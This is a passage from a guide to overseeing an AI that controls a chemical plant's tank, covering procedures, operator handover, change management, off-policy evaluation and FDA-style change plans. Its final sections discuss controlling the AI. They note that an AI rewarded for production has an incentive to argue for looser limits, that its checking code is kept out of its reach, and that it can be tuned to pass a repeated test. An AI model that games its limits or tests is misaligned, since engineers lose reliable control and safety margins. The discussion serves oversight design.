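Pilots accepted monitoring partly because of limits on how anyone could use the data. International rules require airlines' programmes to be non-punitive. Since 2001, the US aviation regulator has promised not to use data from approved programmes to penalise airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. That promise binds only the regulator, so a pilot's protection from their employer depends on the airline's agreement with its staff.

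The argument for discipline is that a manager who learns of a dangerous employee has a duty to act, and the argument against it is that people who fear punishment stop explaining what happened. American Airlines' programme for pilots to report their own mistakes lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on protection from discipline.

Fear of punishment damages automatic records less, because a recorder keeps working whether or not people trust it. But the operator still supplies the reasons for an intervention. If the plant punishes late responses, she can acknowledge every alarm immediately and investigate later, which would improve her recorded times without making the tank safer. She can also select "precaution" as the reason when she intervened because she misread the screen.

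A plant therefore has good reasons to copy the airlines. The operating record keeps operators' names for auditors and accident investigators, but people who review routine trends see only a code. The plant and its staff can agree in advance on the few cases that justify revealing a name, such as deliberately disabling an alarm. This agreement matters more than the code in a small plant, because everyone there knows who was on shift.

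### Turning a finding into a written procedure

A finding changes what operators do only if it becomes an instruction they can follow under pressure. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR), a US workplace safety rule, gives a useful structure. The rule applies to processes with large enough quantities of certain dangerous chemicals, so it might not cover the invented tank.

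Paragraph (f) requires written steps for each phase of operation, including start-up, normal and temporary operation, emergency shutdown, and restart after an emergency shutdown. The procedure must state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. At Milford Haven, the decision about emergency shutdown went wrong. For each operating limit, the procedure must give the consequences of a deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it. It must also describe the safety systems and their functions.

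The stuck valve could lead to this procedure for the tank:

| Part | Invented procedure |
|---|---|
| Limit | The steam valve reaches within 2 percentage points of its accepted command in 5 seconds. Two misses in a row sound an alarm |
| Consequence of deviation | The tank may heat by 1 °C a minute, which can spoil the batch and cause a trip in about ten minutes |
| Corrective steps | Close the hand valve. Switch the AI to manual mode. Check on both thermometers that the temperature stops rising within a minute |
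| Emergency shutdown | If the temperature is still rising after that minute, the shift operator shuts down the tank without asking for permission |
| Safety system | A separate trip cuts off the steam at 90 °C. Do not wait for it |

The first step is to close the hand valve because that is safe whether the control valve has stuck or its position sensor has failed. Diagnosis, the slowest stage of the response, no longer delays this step because the operator can do it afterwards. HSE's guidance on control systems, citing EEMUA 191, recommends that the written response to a safety alarm be simple, obvious and always the same.

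The rule requires employers to review procedures as often as necessary and to certify every year that they are current and accurate. If the AI changes every night, a procedure could become outdated long before the next certification. For example, the instruction "the AI will close the valve at 81 °C" could be wrong after the next update, while one based on the valve's measured position would still be right.

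### Handing control to a person

Paragraph (f) doesn't list the handover from automatic to manual control as a separate phase, so a plant with an AI should add it. The operator needs to know that she is now in control, why the AI stopped, and what the equipment is doing. For the tank, one screen could show both temperatures, the set point, the valve's command and position, and the AI's last few proposals.

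The operator may have to take over from the AI when conditions are already difficult. For example, the problems that automatically ended AI control in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials are most likely in such conditions. If AI control of the tank ends in the same way, a conventional controller should take over first, unless the valve itself has failed. This gives the operator time to understand the situation before she has to move anything by hand.

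The procedure should also cover returning control to the AI. If the operator closes the hand valve but leaves the AI running, the AI will respond to the falling tank temperature by opening the control valve further, perhaps to 100%. When she reopens the hand valve, steam will surge into the tank. The procedure should therefore require her to set the control valve to 0%, open the hand valve, check that the control valve moves, and only then switch the AI back on.

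### Practising without the AI

The better the AI works, the less practice operators get at controlling the tank themselves. Airlines have had the same problem. In 2013, the US aviation regulator said an analysis of flight data and accidents had found an increase in manual flying errors, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

The US chemical rule requires refresher training at least every three years, or more often if necessary, and a record of how the employer checked that each person understood it. Three years is probably too long to go without practising a skill that an operator may need within minutes. The tank's operators could each run an ordinary batch by hand every month and practise handling a stuck valve on a simulator.

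If five operators each respond to one simulated fault a month, the plant will have 60 response times a year, just enough to estimate the 95th percentile. These times will probably be shorter than in real faults because the operators expect something to go wrong. Running some drills without warning, while the operator is busy with other work, would make the drills more realistic. The plant should record drill times separately from those for real alarms and compare the two. If operators take two minutes to respond in drills but six to respond to real alarms, they know what to do, and the delay is more likely to come from the alarm, the screen or the rest of their workload.

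## How is a proposed change tested before it takes effect?

A rewritten procedure, a new alarm or a higher set point can turn out to be wrong in use. Chemical plants therefore put such changes through management of change, a formal review they must complete before altering equipment, limits or procedures.

### What the proposal has to contain

Paragraph (l) of the US chemical safety rule, in eCFR's text from August 2026, requires employers to address five matters before any change to a covered process. For the proposal to raise the invented tank's highest set point from 80 to 82 °C, the entries might be:

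| Matter the rule lists | Invented entry for the tank |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Peak temperatures from 59 batches, the calculated margin at 82 °C, and the supplier's wear figures for the lining |
| Effect on safety and health | With a stuck valve, the tank reaches the alarm in three minutes instead of five, and the trip in eight instead of ten |
| Changes to operating procedures | The new limit, and what to do if a batch runs hotter than predicted |
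| Time period | A trial of 69 batches, after which the limit returns to 80 °C unless the plant approves it permanently |
| Authorisation | The process engineer and the operations manager |

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new steam valve of the same type. It is safer to treat a new version of the AI as a change, even if installing it only means replacing a file, because the specification for a learned controller rarely determines which command it sends in each state.

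For the hazard review, the plant can borrow the rule's requirements for analysing a whole process. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must be an employee with experience of that process. One permitted method is to ask "what if" questions. For example, the team could ask what would happen if the thermometer read 3 °C too low, a problem that would not show up in the records of good batches. At a set point of 82 °C, the tank would really be at 85 °C, its alarm temperature, but an alarm that used the same thermometer would stay silent.

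### Four ways to test a change

CISA recommends testing an AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. An engineer has four main methods:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded inputs | Where the new version's commands differ from the old one's, and whether any break a limit | How the equipment would have responded to the different commands |
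| Simulation | The response to new commands, including during faults too dangerous to cause on purpose | Anything the simulator's designers left out or got wrong |
| Shadow mode | Problems with live data, such as late readings, and behaviour in today's conditions | The results of its own commands |
| Limited live trial | The real response of the equipment and the operators | Rare faults, slow damage, and conditions outside the trial |

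Shadow mode can't show how a new controller would respond to the effects of its own commands, because the equipment never carries them out. Suppose the tank is at 72 °C, the controller in charge holds the valve at 40%, and a new controller in shadow mode proposes 70%. By the heating formula used earlier for fault-finding, the tank warms by 3.7 °C in five minutes, to 75.7 °C. With the valve at 70%, it would have warmed by 8.5 °C, to 80.5 °C. The new controller never receives the 80.5 °C reading, so the test can't show whether it would have closed the valve in time. Replay has the same weakness, because every recorded reading reflects the old controller's commands.

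Unlike replay, a simulator responds to the new commands. But if engineers fitted it to records from batches at or below 80 °C, its predictions for 82 °C are extrapolations, which only physics or a live trial can check. The methods therefore work best in sequence. Replay takes little enough effort to run on every new version, and simulation can cover faults such as stuck valves and frozen thermometers, which probably wouldn't occur in a month of live running.

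### Estimating the results of a different controller

Sometimes old records can show roughly how well a new controller would have performed. The method, called off-policy evaluation, works if the old controller chose partly at random. (A policy is a controller's rule for choosing commands.) Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give the standard estimate, which for one decision per batch is:

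V = (1/*n*) × sum of [(new probability ÷ logged probability) × result]

Here *n* is the number of batches. The logged probability is the chance that the old controller would choose the command it chose, and the new probability is the chance that the new controller would choose the same command in the same state. The ratio gives more weight to commands that the new controller would use more often than the old one.

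Suppose the tank's AI chooses one valve setting for warming up each batch, and the result is 1 if the batch finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. Ten invented batches, all starting in similar conditions, went like this:

| Valve setting | Batches | On time | Logged probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

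V = (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8

The old controller finished 60% of its batches on time, and the estimate for the new one is 80%. But ten batches are far too few to rely on. If one of the two batches at 70% had finished late, both figures would have been 50%.

Low logged probabilities worsen this problem by producing large weights. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with a small sample, leaving an action out can give a smaller average error than trying it very rarely. Long sequences of commands also produce large weights, because the ratios for each command are multiplied together. A ten-minute warm-up contains 60 control cycles. If the new controller were 10% more likely than the old one to send each recorded command, that batch would get a weight of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300.

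The software has to save each probability when it makes the choice. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) describes the necessary record as the context, the action, the result and the action's probability. An engineer can rarely work out the probability later by counting how often the AI chose each command in the same state, because a tank with several changing measurements is almost never in exactly the same state twice. The saved probability also has to be for the command the valve accepted. If the AI proposes 70% with a probability of 0.3 and 75% with a probability of 0.2, and the limit checks reduce 75% to 70%, the valve receives 70% with a probability of 0.5.

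### Why the method fails for a predictable controller

If a controller always gives the same command in a given state, every other command has a probability of 0 in that state, and the records contain no results for it. The formula in effect counts those missing results as zero. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this makes the estimate too low by exactly the amount the untried commands would have contributed.

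Suppose the old controller had used 60% for all ten batches and five had finished on time. Each batch would get a weight of 0.4 ÷ 1, so the estimate for the new controller would be 5 × 0.4 ÷ 10, or 20%. If batches at 70% always finish on time, the correct figure is 80%.

Counting missing results as zero is more dangerous when estimating harm, because it makes the new controller look safer than it is. Suppose no batch at 60% sets off an alarm but half of those at 70% would. The new controller would set off an alarm in 30% of batches, but the estimate would be zero.

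Online advertising has the same difficulty. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that the highest bidder in an advertising auction always wins, so the records can't show how the losing advertisements would have performed. Tanaka and colleagues address a similar problem in ranked lists by using the randomness in what people click, but a steam valve has no users whose choices could provide that randomness.

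*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers a partial remedy for controllers that switch between commands at a threshold, by comparing cases just above and below it. If the tank's controller uses 70% when the liquid arrives below 20 °C and 60% otherwise, batches arriving at 19.9 and 20.1 °C are nearly identical but receive different commands. Comparing them shows the effect of the setting for liquid that arrives near 20 °C, but not for liquid that arrives at 10 °C.

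The better remedy is to plan some variation before the trial by choosing at random between two settings that engineers already consider safe. Random choice conflicts with rules that favour predictable controllers, such as the EU's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. A plant under such rules could leave the AI unchanged and have a person schedule the variations.

None of this helps with the proposal for 82 °C. The limit checks refused every request above 80 °C, so the old batches contain no results from such commands to reweight. The plant needs to test the change with physics calculations, a simulator and eventually a live trial.

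### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

The tank has two proposals waiting: the higher set point, and an alarm at 83 °C instead of 85 °C to give operators more time. An engineer can check both with the SafeOpt rule and its earlier figures, a minimum margin of 0.5 °C and a loss of up to 1.2 °C for each degree added to the set point, or 2.4 °C for the rise to 82 °C. At a set point of 80 °C, the margin's lower bound is 3.0 °C with the present alarm and 1.0 °C with the earlier one:

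| Highest set point | Alarm at 85 °C | Alarm at 83 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 3.0 °C: passes | 1.0 °C: passes |
| 82 °C | 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 °C: passes | 1.0 − 2.4 = −1.4 °C: fails |

Each change passes on its own, but the two fail together because ordinary batches could set off the alarm. With the alarm at 83 °C, the set point could rise by only about 0.4 °C. If the production team tested only the set point and the safety team tested only the alarm, both teams could calculate correctly and approve their changes on the same day.

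Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five pending changes can be combined in 26 ways, counting groups of two or more. The plant can introduce changes one at a time and repeat each test against the limits that will be in force when the change takes effect. For the tank, the earlier alarm should probably be introduced first, because some operators already respond too slowly for the current alarm, while the higher set point only saves time. The set-point proposal would then fail its repeated test and go back to the engineers.

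### Approval, introduction and reversal

Suppose the plant decides to keep the alarm at 85 °C and test the higher set point. The live trial is itself a change, so the plant has to approve it before it starts and then decide separately whether to make the new limit permanent. The US rule requires the employer to inform and train the affected operators, maintenance staff and contractors before the changed part of the process starts up. If the change affects the written procedures or the safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower temperature limits, the employer has to update them. If a modification is large enough to change the safety information, the employer also has to hold a review before start-up to confirm that the procedures are ready and the training is complete.

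In a staged trial for the tank, a copy of the AI that is permitted to request 82 °C could first run in shadow mode for two weeks. The plant could then run ten batches with a limit of 81 °C and an engineer present, followed by 59 batches at 82 °C. The new limit and the code that enforces it have to take effect at the same time, which did not happen in the earlier audit example.

The plant should write down the conditions for reversing the change before the trial, while nobody has an interest in explaining away a bad result. An alarm should be one condition, and a peak temperature above what the margin calculation predicts should be another, because it would give an earlier warning. The calculation predicts that ordinary batches will peak at no more than 83.2 °C with a set point of 81 °C, and 84.4 °C with a set point of 82 °C. A higher peak would suggest that the calculation was wrong, even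 if no alarm sounded, so the limit should go back to 80 °C until engineers know why.

Restoring an old limit takes seconds, but it doesn't repair wear that occurred under the new one. In the earlier example, the tank's lining wears twice as fast at 82 °C. Going back to an older version of the AI also needs testing beforehand, because that version may not work with newer checking code. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

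### Changes approved in advance

A full review of every change is impossible for a controller that retrains each night. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, since a significant change to a device normally needs a new application to the regulator. Its solution is a "predetermined change control plan", which the regulator approves along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

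- **Description of modifications.** The specific changes planned, how often they will happen, and whether software will apply them automatically.
- **Modification protocol.** The data, retraining methods and tests for each change, with the pass mark set in advance, and the way updates will reach users.
- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together.

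The last part would have caught the conflict between the tank's two changes, if both were in the same plan.

If a modified device fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record it and leave the change out. The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. For the tank, the comparison with the original would prevent a slow rise in peak temperature. If each night's version could let batches peak 0.1 °C hotter than the last, 30 nights could use up the whole 3.0 °C margin even though every version passed the comparison with the one before it.

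The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this improvement because the plan contained no method for testing it. In another, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients covered by the plan but judges the results against a different reference from the one in the plan. That also needs a new application, as do most changes to a plan itself. The final guidance, reissued in August 2025, also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

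A plant could write a similar plan for nightly retraining. The plan might allow new weights but no new inputs, limits or checking code, and require each version to pass a fixed set of replays and simulated faults. If a version failed, the previous night's version would stay in service. The plant would need to replace the simulated faults from time to time, because developers who see the same test every night can end up tuning the AI to pass it.

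The comparison with medical devices is imperfect, however, because the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, while the US chemical rule lets employers authorise changes under their own procedures. The chemical rule also has no separate route for changes approved in advance. An employer could argue that one review of the whole plan addresses the five matters for every update within it, but it would be wise to get the regulator's view before relying on that argument.

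### Should an AI be able to change its own limits?

The argument for letting an AI change its own limits is that it can act faster than a review, which may take weeks. The right limit for the tank may depend on that day's weather, batch size and valve condition. If the valve began responding slowly at 3 a.m., an AI could lower the maximum set point immediately. A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions, so it wastes capacity when conditions are better.

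The argument against letting the AI revise its own limits is that they exist to contain its mistakes. If the AI's thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the AI will overheat the tank, and the same false readings will make it seem safe to raise the temperature limit. One fault would then defeat both the controller and its protection. An AI rewarded for production also has an incentive to find evidence for higher limits, because every limit that restricts it reduces output.

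CISA suggests putting an advisory AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. Where an AI updates control logic itself, CISA recommends points at which a person has to intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the equipment's state. In *Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley likewise argue that an industrial AI can learn continuously, but that improvements should reach the equipment only through controlled processes. They also want a single update to deliver a changed constraint to every agent. This is convenient, but it would also send a mistaken limit to every agent at once. Their article is an opinion piece with no test results, and its lead author works for XMPro, a software company.

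A limit may have to be lowered quickly, but separate approval matters most when it is raised. The tank's AI could therefore be allowed to move its own highest set point anywhere between 75 and 80 °C, a range people have already approved, with each change recorded. It could propose 82 °C but not apply it. It should not be able to change the alarm, the trip or the checking code, even to tighten them, because tightening an alarm or a trip can also do harm. The checking code should run under an account the AI can't use, as the recorder does.

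Even if an AI can only propose changes, its proposals need some control, because it can produce them far faster than engineers can review them, and a tired reviewer may start approving them unread. Useless changes can also pass a test by luck. If the AI proposes 100 changes with no real benefit and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The plant should therefore record rejected proposals as well as successful ones, and repeat the test on new batches before approving any change that passed.
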